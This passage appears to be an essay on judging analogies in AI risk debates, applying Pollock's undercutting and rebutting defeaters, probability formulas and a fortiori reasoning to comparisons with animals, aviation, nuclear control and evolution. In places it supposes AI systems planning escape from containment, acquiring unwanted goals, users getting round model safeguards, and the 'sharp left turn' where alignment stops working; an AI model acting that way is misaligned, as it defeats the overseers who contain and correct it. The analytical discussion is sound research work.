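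Writing out the two connections supports him on that point. A hand-reared chimpanzee is dangerous because it inherits dispositions that its upbringing doesn't remove. A golden retriever is usually safe because breeders successfully selected for friendliness over many generations. To apply the chimpanzee comparison to AI, we need to know whether training leaves behind tendencies that developers didn't want and can't remove. To apply the retriever comparison, we need to know whether rewarding friendly behaviour produces a system that is also friendly in new situations. These are questions about AI training, and we can't answer them by studying either animal.

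Barnett's complaint about Google Maps is less convincing. He agrees that it is a bad analogy but says that people who reject it should be as strict with the chimpanzee analogy. But the difference Cotra pointed out doesn't count against the chimpanzee analogy, because nobody writes a chimpanzee's behaviour in code either. She can consistently reject one analogy and keep the other. An objection to the chimpanzee analogy needs a different basis, such as that developers can adjust an AI's dispositions directly and an animal's keeper can't.

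One commenter who replied to Barnett thought he should have judged each comparison by the point it was making, rather than by what it compared AI with. Future AI is like aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and unlike them in others. The commenter mentioned someone who had compared language models to mattresses. It would be silly to object that you can't sleep on a language model, because sleeping had nothing to do with the point of the comparison.

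Barnett agreed that an analogy can be helpful or misleading depending on the argument, but selective criticism bothered him. In his experience, people on forums such as LessWrong object much more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than he thinks they would if he compared it to aliens, even though nobody has met an alien. The commenter suggested that some of these people simply disagreed with the point he was making. Another participant said that people have limited time and spend it criticizing bad arguments for conclusions they think are wrong. If so, the fact that people don't criticize an analogy is weak evidence that they find it convincing.

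Selective criticism shows where to look for differences that nobody has examined. If Barnett is right about the forums, their readers should look harder at the alien comparison. He thinks the word "alien" brings to mind beings that share neither our history nor our concepts and are bent on some goal such as extermination. Each of these is a claim about future AI that needs its own support. But being selective doesn't make a critic's objection irrelevant. If dogs differ from AI systems in a way that removes the reason for expecting friendliness, that difference counts even if the person pointing it out has never questioned the alien comparison.

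One commenter proposed that writers present their analogy next to a plausible rival and explain why AI is closer to one than the other, or where it falls between them. This would be a good habit, because explaining why the chimpanzee is a better comparison than the retriever requires saying what makes chimpanzees dangerous.

### When a disanalogy is only a caution

David Manheim, who has written about both AI and biological risks, argued that biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk. He listed disanalogies between the two and called them "much more compelling" than the analogies. But he also wrote that the disanalogies were a caution against analogising, and not in themselves a reason to reject similar strategies in the two fields.

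A commenter objected that a disanalogy can't be compelling on its own. He asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. That question has no answer without a topic, because the two men are extremely similar in a conversation about the hearts and blood vessels of animals but probably not in one about films. Manheim replied that he was responding to people who had compared AI with biology carelessly. He likened this to saying that anyone who dislikes one of the two men will probably dislike the other, and a general warning seemed reasonable to him in that situation.

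The commenter is right about the logic, for the same reason that Goodman's luggage has no overall similarity. Manheim's warning can still be useful. If arguments from biology to AI have often gone wrong, a listener has good reason to give the next one no weight until the person making it states the connection. But the warning doesn't show whether that argument is good.

Suppose two people want AI developers to borrow practices from laboratories that handle pathogens. One recommends sealed facilities because they keep dangerous organisms in. But sealed facilities work partly because a virus can't study the building and plan a way out, and a capable AI system might be able to. Their success with pathogens therefore gives little reason to expect that they would be enough to contain such a system. The other person recommends stricter precautions for work with more dangerous systems, because an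 accident there would do more harm. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the dangerous thing can plan, so this difference doesn't weaken it.

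## Decide whether the difference cancels, reduces or reverses the support

Flying became much safer during the twentieth century, partly because investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed and published their findings, so manufacturers and airlines everywhere could fix the faults. Someone might infer that serious AI incidents will also become rarer as developers learn from them. One critic objects that an AI developer can keep an incident secret, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. Another objects that a new airliner does much the same job as the one before it, while each new AI system takes on tasks that no earlier system could do, and so can fail in new ways.

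If developers keep incidents secret, others can't learn from them, and the history of flying is no longer a reason to expect improvement. Incidents might still become rarer, perhaps because developers find better training methods. The point about new tasks, however, is a reason to expect more incidents, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with flying.

### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock introduced this distinction in 1970. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) explains it with an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that the object is lit by red lights, which can make things of other colours look red. This removes your reason without giving you a reason to think the object isn't red, because red objects look red in red light too. Pollock calls the information about the lights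 an undercutting defeater. It makes you doubt that the object would look red only if it were red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion itself, such as a report from someone who saw the object in daylight and says it is white.

The point about secrecy undercuts the argument from aviation, while the point about new tasks rebuts its conclusion. Most disanalogies undercut, because an analogy supports its conclusion through a connection, and a difference usually shows only that the target lacks something the connection needs. The same result may still come about in another way. A difference rebuts if it is itself evidence against the conclusion, or if it comes with a counteranalogy, a rival comparison that supports a contrary conclusion. One test is that a difference rebuts if it would give someone who has never heard the analogy a reason to doubt the conclusion.

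Language models learn to imitate human writing. By this test, that undercuts the argument that a model has feelings because it talks like people who have them, but it isn't evidence that the model has no feelings.

One piece of information can also both remove the support for a conclusion and count against that conclusion, as McGrath (2021) notes in *Undercutting Defeat*. Accident reports make flying safer because manufacturers learn from them what to fix. Developers can also learn what to fix from a report on how a user got an AI system to do something dangerous, but other users may learn from it how to do the same. If such reports help those users more than they help developers, publishing them won't make AI safer in the way it made flying safer, and we will have a reason to expect more incidents.

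The effect of a difference is easiest to see when someone has counted cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that users got round the safeguards of 70 per cent of a company's models within a week of release, so you expect the same of the next one. You then learn that the company will release it only to selected customers, and that users got round the safeguards of only 30 per cent of earlier models released that way. Under Pollock's rule for inferences from statistics, the narrower figure undercuts the argument from the wider one because the two rates differ. It also rebuts the conclusion, since the safeguards of most models released to selected customers lasted the week. A narrower figure of 90 per cent would still undercut the argument from the 70 per cent figure, but it would provide a better argument for the same conclusion.

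### Four ways to answer an analogy

After a gunman killed sixteen children at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, many people called for a ban on handguns. *Reasoning by multiple analogies* (Shelley, 1999) discusses Prince Philip's argument against the ban. If a cricketer went into a school and battered people to death, he asked, "are you going to ban cricket bats?" Alison Crozier, whose daughter died at Dunblane, answered that golf clubs are made for sport and "Guns are made to kill."

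Her reply undercuts the Prince's argument, which depends on bats and handguns being about equally easy to kill with. An object's purpose doesn't settle how dangerous it is, but something designed to kill usually does so faster and from further away. There could still be other reasons for or against a ban.

Shelley later distinguished four counterarguments to an analogy: false analogy, misanalogy, disanalogy and counteranalogy. They can be told apart by what the critic thinks has gone wrong, as these AI examples show:

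- **False analogy:** the supposed likeness isn't there. Someone argues that developers reward a model as a trainer rewards a dog with biscuits, so the model will come to crave reward as the dog craves biscuits. A critic replies that the model's "reward" is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust its parameters. The model need never perceive it, so the cases may share little more than a word.
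- **Misanalogy:** the arguer has misdescribed the source, and a correct description supports something else. Someone says that treaties stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, so treaties will stop the spread of dangerous AI. A critic replies that five states had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and that others have acquired them since. The nuclear case then suggests that treaties come late and work only partly.
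- **Disanalogy:** the source is as the arguer describes it, but the target differs. The point about secret AI incidents is an example.
- **Counteranalogy:** another source supports a contrary conclusion. Someone who expects AI systems to acquire unwanted goals, because natural selection produced creatures with goals of their own, may be told that selective breeding has given people friendly dogs.

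A successful charge of false analogy removes a premise, so, like an undercutter, it takes away the argument's support for its conclusion without supporting the opposite one. Pointing out a misanalogy can do more, because the corrected comparison may support the opposite conclusion. A counteranalogy does argue for the opposite conclusion, but it is only as strong as the connection it relies on, and the defender can look for disanalogies in it.

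When an analogy and a counteranalogy are equally good, we have to rely on whatever other evidence there is. Pollock describes a similar situation in which Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, says that it isn't. He thinks you should believe neither of them.

### Partial defeat

Few differences remove all of an argument's support. If developers hid some incidents and reported others, the argument from aviation would be weaker but would still provide some support.

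Philosophers have described similar effects on reasons for acting. Jonathan Dancy calls a fact that weakens a reason an attenuator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Other facts can disable a reason completely, as an undercutting defeater does, or reverse it. For example, the pleasure an act would give is normally a reason to do it, but it is a reason against the act if the pleasure is in someone else's suffering.

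In a 2001 paper, Pollock tried to work out how strongly a conclusion is justified when the arguments for and against it differ in strength. He had come to think that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright can still reduce the justification for its conclusion. He called such defeaters diminishers. If a reliable forecaster predicts rain and a less reliable neighbour predicts sunshine, you should still expect rain, but a little less confidently.

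He also came to accept a limited version of a claim he had previously denied, that several defeaters can together defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone. He calls this collaborative defeat. Secrecy, the difficulty of tracing an AI system's behaviour to a cause, and the speed with which developers replace one model with another might each leave the argument from aviation standing, but if all three hold, there may be very little left of it. Showing that each difference isn't enough on its own may therefore not be enough to save the argument.

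Another of Pollock's principles is that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. If nothing else bears on the conclusion, it is as justified as the weakest premise or reason in the argument. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that the claim that investigations made flying safer has a strength of 0.9, and the step from aviation to AI has a strength of 0.6. The argument then has a strength of 0.6, and any difference between aviation and AI that weakens that step also weakens the argument. If a historian finds that investigations contributed less than people thought, and so lowers 0.9 to 0.7, the argument's strength is still 0.6.

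This explains why critics do well to attack the step from source to target, which is usually the least certain part of an analogy. It is harder to accept that damage to the other parts doesn't weaken the argument. If investigations contributed less to aviation safety than we thought, we should presumably expect less from them in AI, and a calculation with probabilities gives that result.

### A calculation

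The probability of the conclusion, P, can be estimated from three numbers:

P = t·q + (1 − t)·b

Here t is the probability that the connection carries over to the target, and q is the probability of the conclusion if it does. The background probability, b, is how likely the conclusion is given everything except the analogy. The formula adds the probability that the connection carries over and the conclusion is true to the probability that the connection doesn't carry over and the conclusion is still true, using b as the conclusion's probability in the second case.

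For the argument from aviation, suppose that t is 0.6, q is 0.9 and b is 0.2. These numbers, like all those that follow, are invented for illustration. The possibility that the connection carries over contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the possibility that it doesn't contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability that serious AI incidents become rarer is therefore 0.62. A difference can change it in several ways:

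| Effect of the difference | t | q | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Undercuts partly, halving t | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Undercuts completely | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Halves t and is evidence against the conclusion | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Undercuts completely and is evidence against the conclusion | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the difference completely undercuts the analogy, the probability falls to 0.20 rather than 0, because the other reasons for expecting fewer incidents are unaffected. It falls below 0.20 only when the difference is also a reason to expect more incidents, which lowers b.

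Now suppose there are strong independent reasons to expect fewer incidents, so b is 0.6. With the same t and q, P starts at 0.78 and falls only to 0.60 when the critic completely undercuts the analogy, so the conclusion is still more likely than not.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

P = b + t(q − b)

The second term, t(q − b), is what the analogy adds to the background probability. It is 0.42 when b is 0.2 and 0.18 when b is 0.6. Halving t halves this contribution. If q equals b, the analogy adds nothing, so undercutting it has no effect. Two people who agree about a disanalogy can therefore still disagree about how much it should change anyone's mind, because their background probabilities differ.

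### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the connection either carries over or doesn't, but causes often carry over weakly. For example, developers might learn slowly, or from only half of their incidents, and incidents might then become only a little rarer. One remedy is to assign separate probabilities to the connection carrying over fully, partly and not at all. A rougher remedy is to lower q.

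It also assumes that a difference changes only the numbers we expect it to change. AI systems keep taking on new tasks, which is a reason to expect more incidents even if developers learn well from old ones, so this difference should lower q as well as b. If q falls to 0.7 and b to 0.1 while t stays at 0.6, P is 0.46. Changing b alone would give 0.58, which understates the drop in P.

A subtler problem is that the formula uses b, the background probability, as the probability of the conclusion when the connection fails. Even for someone who has never thought about aviation, b may already include some chance that developers will learn from incidents. Suppose this person puts that chance at 0.1, and thinks incidents will become rarer with probability 0.9 if developers do learn. Learning then contributes 0.09 to their background probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.11 comes from the 0.9 chance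 that developers don't learn, so the probability of fewer incidents in that case is 0.11 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.12, rather than 0.20.

If a critic shows that aviation provides no evidence about AI, this person's probability returns to 0.20. It falls further, to 0.12, if the critic shows that developers definitely won't learn from incidents, because that rules out one way for the conclusion to come true. The formula gives 0.20 in both cases. Its error is small when the conclusion could come true in many other ways, but large when the way ruled out was nearly the only one.

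Nobody can measure t for an AI system that doesn't exist, so the results are no more precise than the guesses behind them. The calculation still helps people find what they disagree about. If one person gets 0.6 and another gets 0.2, they can check whether they disagree about the connection, about what would follow from it, or about the evidence unrelated to the analogy.

### When one difference is fatal

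A single difference defeats an analogical argument if it removes something the connection needs, the target has no substitute for it, and no other connection supports the conclusion. The third dimension defeats the inference about doubling a cube in this way. The other similarities between squares and cubes no longer support the conclusion, because they supported it only through that connection.

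Many analogies have more than one connection. Flying may also have become safer because passengers avoided airlines with bad records. If each connection independently has a 0.6 chance of carrying over to AI, the chance that at least one of the two does is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. With q still at 0.9 and b at 0.2, P is about 0.79. A difference that removes one connection lowers P to 0.62, the value for a single connection.

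Pollock would treat this case differently, because he denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than the better one does alone. If they are equally strong, losing one should leave the conclusion just as justified. That seems wrong here, because two independent ways for AI to become safer make it more likely that it will, so losing one should make us less confident. On either view, though, a difference that removes one of two connections doesn't cancel the support.

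A difference also weakens the argument without defeating it if the connection becomes less likely to carry over but still could, or if the result would be less certain even if the connection did carry over. Keeping incidents secret probably has this effect, since some still become public and developers can learn from their own. If the probability that incidents will become rarer falls from 0.62 to 0.41, it is no longer true that they probably will, but there is still a fair chance.

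A difference doesn't affect the argument's support if it changes none of the three numbers. Aircraft have wings and AI systems don't, but investigators could learn from incidents with either. A relevant difference can also be harmless if the target has a substitute for what it lacks. AI incidents leave no wreckage, but if developers keep complete records of what their systems did, investigators can examine those instead.

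### Whether undercutting depends on beliefs about one's reasons

Most philosophers who study justification accept the distinction between undercutting and rebutting, but they disagree about how undercutting works. McGrath discusses Scott Sturgeon's objection, using a slightly altered version of his example. A milk taster thinks she uses only taste to tell whether milk has gone off, but she actually uses only smell. She decides that a batch is fine. Someone then tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells.

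By Pollock's definition, this undercuts her belief about the milk, because it is a reason to think that what she smells is no guide to the milk's condition. Sturgeon thinks her belief is still justified, since as far as she knows she never relied on smell. He concludes that doubts about a source undercut a belief only if the person thinks the belief is based on that source. Rebutting evidence counts against a belief whatever the person thinks it is based on.

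Albert Casullo questioned this contrast. Equally strong evidence for and against a claim seems to cancel out whether or not anyone has thought about how strong it is. If rebutting can work without such beliefs, he saw no reason why undercutting should need them. McGrath thinks Sturgeon has found a third kind of defeat, which he calls higher-order defeat. It occurs when someone has a reason to think their belief has an unreliable basis, even if they are mistaken about what the basis is. McGrath defends something close to Pollock's account for beliefs inferred from other beliefs, but thinks it faces problems with beliefs that are not inferred, such as those that come directly from perception.

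Arguments from analogy are inferences, so Pollock's way of classifying disanalogies still works if McGrath is right. But people often make the milk taster's mistake when arguing about AI. Someone may sincerely say that they expect AI to become safer because flying did, when in fact their colleagues' confidence convinced them. A critic who defeats the analogy has answered the argument, but the person may well remain just as confident.

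### A refuted argument is not evidence against its conclusion

Critics who show that an argument fails often wrongly infer that its conclusion is false. This mistake is tempting when they use the method Juthe (2008) examines in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*. The critic constructs an argument that works the same way as the original but is obviously bad, usually because it leads from plausible premises to an absurd conclusion. If the two arguments really are alike, the original must be bad too. Juthe points out that this refutes the argument but not its conclusion.

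Prince Philip's remark about cricket bats can be read as a refutation of this kind. If it had succeeded, it would have shown that the fact that people can kill with handguns isn't enough to justify banning them. It would not have shown that handguns should stay legal, because supporters of a ban could have had better reasons.

The same mistake can favour either side in debates about AI. Ajeya Cotra's objection to the comparison with Google Maps removes one reason for thinking that AI will stay under control, but it doesn't show that AI will get out of control. Likewise, defeating the comparison with natural selection doesn't show that developers will get AI with the goals they want. In the first calculation, a critic who completely undercuts the argument from aviation can bring the probability down from 0.62 to 0.20. The critic may then say that the conclusion is probably false, but only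 because its background probability is low. To bring the probability down to 0.05, the critic would need evidence that incidents won't become rarer.

When an argument fails, that is indirect evidence against its conclusion if many capable people have looked for a good argument, this was the best they found, and they would probably have found a better one if the conclusion were true. The last condition may hold for a claim about a drug that thousands of patients have taken, but it usually won't for a claim about AI systems that nobody has built, because there may be little evidence to find yet even if the claim is true.

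## Check which way the difference points

Microbes live under the ice of frozen lakes in Antarctica. In 1993 the planetary scientist Chris McKay pointed to them as a reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to show that this difference from Antarctica makes the argument for life on ancient Mars stronger than the argument for life there now, although by Hume's rule it should be weaker. Freezing temperatures make life harder, so if microbes can survive in Antarctica, a warmer Mars should have suited them better.

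Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) distinguish generative causes, which make things happen, from preventive causes, which stop them from happening. If the second of two cases lacks a preventive cause that the first has, the cases are less alike, but the effect is more likely in the second. People seem to allow for this when they reason by analogy. In an experiment by Lee and Holyoak, which Colhoun and Gentner describe, participants read about an animal with two features that tended to cause an effect and one that tended to prevent it. When a second animal shared the preventive feature, they rated the two animals as more similar but thought the second less likely to show the effect. Holyoak later added that removing a preventive cause can lower people's confidence if it is unclear which features of the two cases correspond.

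### The a fortiori form

An a fortiori argument concludes that something true of the source holds all the more in the target, because of a difference between them. The legal philosopher Duarte d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, works out its form from an everyday example: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." The full argument runs:

1. There is some level of alcohol at which our friend refuses a drink.
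2. Cider reaches that level.
3. Whisky contains more alcohol than cider.
4. So whisky reaches the level too, and he will refuse it.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth must be. The speaker has to be right that our friend's refusal depends on strength, because if our friend refuses cider for being made from fruit, we can't infer anything about whisky. The speaker doesn't need to know what the level is or exactly how strong whisky is.

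The argument also works when the source falls short of the level and the target ranks lower still. If a strong lock can't keep a burglar out, a weaker one can't either. The argument doesn't work when the source reaches the level and the target ranks lower. For example, someone who refuses whisky because it is too strong may or may not drink cider.

An a fortiori argument supports only the same conclusion about the target as about the source, not a larger one. Duarte d'Almeida discusses a widow whose lawyer said she would have received £350,000 in a divorce and so, a fortiori, should receive £450,000 now that her husband had died. The Court of Appeal rejected that step. At best, the comparison showed that she should get as much as in a divorce, and she needed a separate argument for the other £100,000.

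### Three conditions

With cider and whisky, anyone can read the alcohol content off the label. People who argue about AI seldom have such a scale, and usually have only a difference that seems to push in one direction. It supports an a fortiori argument on three conditions:

1. We know whether the difference makes the conclusion more likely or less likely.
2. The effect keeps that direction over the whole range from the source to the target.
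3. The difference does not also affect the conclusion by a second route, in the opposite direction.

Even the Mars example needs care on the first condition. In a later interview with SpaceDaily, McKay said that cold "isn't really the issue" on Mars and that the real obstacle to liquid water is low air pressure. Raising the pressure from 6 to about 100 millibars, a tenth of Earth's at sea level, would allow liquid water even on a very cold Mars, because ice floats and insulates the water beneath it, as it does in the Antarctic lakes. Mars Daily's *Mars Exploration News* (2003) reports his view that early Mars was very cold but could still support life. So warmth may contribute little to the argument. The conclusion still holds because, as McKay explains in the American Museum of Natural History's *Looking For Life In Antarctica... and on Mars*, early Mars probably had a thicker atmosphere,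 which would have raised the pressure as well as the temperature.

Venus shows why the second condition matters. It is also warmer than Antarctica, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead. Warmth helps life only up to a point, and someone who knew only that a planet was warmer than Antarctica could not tell whether it was past that point.

Duarte d'Almeida discusses a shipping case that fails the third condition. An insurer argued over a cargo of petrol in drums. Such a cargo substantially increases the risk of losing a steel ship in a fire, and witnesses suggested that this applied a fortiori to a wooden ship, since an explosion would be even more certain to destroy it. But a wooden ship is also much more likely to burn without any petrol. On appeal, Lord Justice Younger found that a fire fierce enough to reach the drums would already have doomed this wooden ship, which also carried fuel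 oil and 600 tons of wooden staves. The petrol therefore added less risk to the wooden ship than it would have added to a steel one.

### The nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Three differences come up again and again in them. AI is software and not physical material, private firms dominate its development whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on, and it advances faster. Critics often treat such differences as reasons to drop the comparison, but each has to be set against a particular conclusion. Here are two:

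| Difference | "International control can work" | "Control will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| AI is software | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Private firms develop it | Probably weakens it | Probably strengthens it |
| It advances faster | Weakens it, unless alarm at the speed brings governments together | Strengthens it, with the same exception |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can independently check nuclear inspectors' measurements against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but AI chips are not radioactive.

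Suppose inspectors would discover 90 per cent of secret uranium enrichment plants but only 60 per cent of secret AI training runs (these figures are invented). This difference makes control harder for AI, but it doesn't settle whether control can work. That depends on how likely discovery must be to deter a government from cheating. If a 50 per cent chance is enough, control can work for both AI and nuclear weapons. If it takes 70 per cent, control can work only for nuclear weapons.

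An optimist can't establish the first conclusion a fortiori, because inspectors would find it harder to discover cheating on AI than on nuclear weapons. A pessimist can use the downward form and argue that since nuclear inspections did not catch every cheat in time, inspections that discover even less won't either. But the pessimist has to assume that control will be harder, which needs separate evidence, and the argument can't establish how much harder it will be.

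Experts disagree about whether AI development can be verified. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "fundamentally unverifiable", because anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) can copy them instantly and developers can train models in secret. Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification Hatz discusses, thinks enough preparation could reduce the problems to a size that nuclear arms control has handled successfully, and would have inspectors concentrate on chips. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, favour controlling chips too, because chips are physical and their supply chain is concentrated. They concede that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. "Fundamentally unverifiable" therefore seems too strong for training runs that need huge numbers of chips, but closer to the truth for copies of a finished model.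 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, though, that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice.

A treaty binds governments, so a government that signs one on AI must then make private firms comply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also argues that starting to develop AI costs less than starting to develop nuclear weapons, and that better algorithms keep lowering the cost, so more parties have to cooperate. Both differences make AI harder to control.

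There may be a second route, however, by which the role of private firms makes control easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control treaties are rare because inspections that prove a state's compliance also tend to reveal its military secrets. A government might let inspectors into a company's data centre more readily than into a weapons laboratory, but this would help only where the company's work is separate from the military's. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because treaties tend to fail when a weapon is hard to distinguish from civilian technology and closely integrated with it. The second route is probably the weaker one, but it makes the role of private firms a poor basis for an a fortiori argument about control.

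The same difference gives a better argument about secrecy. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. If so, they would also leak from a company with weaker security. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time to do it.

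*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has gaps. If institutions for AI took as long to build, they might be checking for the wrong things by the time they opened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or ways to spread a training run over many sites, could make verification much harder.

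But fast progress can also frighten governments into acting. Zaidi and Dafoe, in Hatz's review, describe how the shock of the atomic bomb led powerful people between 1944 and 1951 to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. One was the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the opportunity was lost. According to several works Hatz reviews, AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to unite opinion about its risks. Alarm is a second route to government action, but it failed in its one nuclear trial, so it does little to offset how much speed weakens the first conclusion.

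Hatz argues that such differences need not make the nuclear comparison less valuable, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. I agree when the comparison serves as a warning, since a difference can strengthen a warning, but the argument doesn't help someone who wants to copy the policy.

### Recalls and safety budgets

Differences can also strengthen reassuring arguments. Carmakers can withdraw a faulty model from the road, although they have to find the owners of perhaps a million cars and persuade them to visit a garage. Many AI developers run their systems on computers they control, and users reach those systems over the internet. If a carmaker can withdraw most of its faulty cars, a developer can even more easily withdraw a faulty system that runs on computers it controls.

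The argument meets all three conditions. Control over the computers makes withdrawal easier, more control makes it easier still, and it is hard to think of a way such control would hinder switching the system off. The same control does mean that one fault can reach every user on the same day, before anyone notices it, but that counts against a different conclusion, that withdrawals will keep the harm small. The argument fails for a model that anyone can download, because its developer has less power to recall it than a carmaker has to recall its cars.

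Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races in a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, and found that investment in safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. So if a developer has released systems for years with few accidents, and now competes with a rival while spending twice as much on safety, we can't assume that the extra spending will make its next system at least as safe as the earlier ones.

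Some invented figures show how. The developer's usual practice is to wait until a system has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The extra safety work halves the risk of any system, so waiting as long as before would bring the risk down to 2 per cent. Instead the developer releases the system early:

| Release | Risk without the extra safety work | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| At the usual time | 4% | 2% |
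| Slightly early | 6% | 3% |
| Very early | 10% | 5% |

Releasing slightly early uses up only part of the gain, so the system is still safer than its predecessors, but releasing very early makes it less safe than they were. To predict which will happen, we would need to know how the developer responds to having a safer system, and we can't infer that from the size of the safety budget.

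## Natural selection, gradient descent and the genome bottleneck

People have drawn two conclusions about AI from human evolution. One is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human capabilities did when people with much the same brains went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons within 100,000 years. The other is that trained systems will end up with goals their developers didn't train them for, as humans ended up wanting many things besides descendants. Nate Soares combined the two in a scenario he called the sharp left turn, in which AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept them aligned stop working.

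Critics often cite the same difference, the genome bottleneck, against both conclusions. But the conclusions rest on different connections, so the bottleneck may be critical to one and not the other.

### What the genome can carry

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits of information, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells that change as a person learns. Storing even one bit per synapse would take nearly 17,000 times as much space as the genome has, so the genome can't list the connections of an adult brain. It contains instructions for growing a brain that can learn, along with some built-in rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness.

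What an animal learns during its life is not written into its genome, whereas gradient descent changes a model's stored learning directly, and developers can keep that learning by copying the model's file. Evolution is closer to choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the step size.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. His argument runs:

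1. Evolution shaped the machinery of learning, and each animal then had to learn for itself.
2. Death wiped out what each generation had learned.
3. Learning is far faster than evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one small change to the species.
4. Culture let people pass some of their learning to their children. If only one part in 10,000 lasted, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
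5. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, and not on searching through millions of short-lived ones. So there is no comparable waste for a new invention to end.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing what earlier models learned would add little, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of what the newest uses. Recovering all that work would be like making the new training run 11 per cent larger, which is far less than a 100,000-fold change.

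Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions, because they won't use landmines. He says that to get a jump in capabilities by the mechanism behind the human one, an AI developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that shapes it, and let it run without supervision.

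He concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will progress.

### Whether the jump is still evidence

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this went much too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, and that the conditions for a repeat are too strict. An inner learner would only need to be better at the things that matter, not a billion times better, and the outer process could supervise it and still fail to control it. He adds that if the clowns' company had come to dominate the car market, that would be relevant to how well companies avoid obvious dangers.

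His main objection starts from an imagined world in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He says it would seem crazy to have the same expectations about AI in that world as in ours, so what happened in our world must be evidence about AI.

Pope answered in a comment on the *Response* that the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the human jump would have been if learning processes had no general tendency to jump. Soares's argument works only if that likelihood is close to zero, but Pope puts it close to one, because the end of the bottleneck would have produced a jump anyway.

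Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Say that someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the general tendency, and is certain that it would have caused a human jump if it exists. Let p be the chance of a human jump if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of the tendency after seeing the jump is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7p):

| p, the chance of a human jump without the general tendency | Chance of the general tendency, given the jump |
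|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 30% |

In the last row, the jump raises the chance of a general tendency only from 30 to 30.2 per cent, yet the same person would have dropped the general tendency altogether on finding that humans had made no jump. Mowshowitz's test therefore shows that the jump is some evidence, but it can't show how much, because a result that everyone expected may be very weak evidence even if its absence would have been strong evidence. Pope calls Mowshowitz's alternative world nearly impossible, as someone with a p close to one should. But "no evidence" is still an overstatement unless p is exactly one.

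Mowshowitz also accused Pope of applying his standard selectively, since Pope often cites similarities between people and AI systems as grounds for optimism. Pope replied that a comparison should depend on whether the causes shared by two processes play the same role in both, not on how similar the processes look. For example, he infers that AI designs needing less data must be possible because human brains learn from far less data than GPT-4. He thinks brains and AI systems share enough of the relevant causes for that inference to work. His reply is the right kind of answer because it states a connection that a critic can examine.

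### How well anyone understands the human jump

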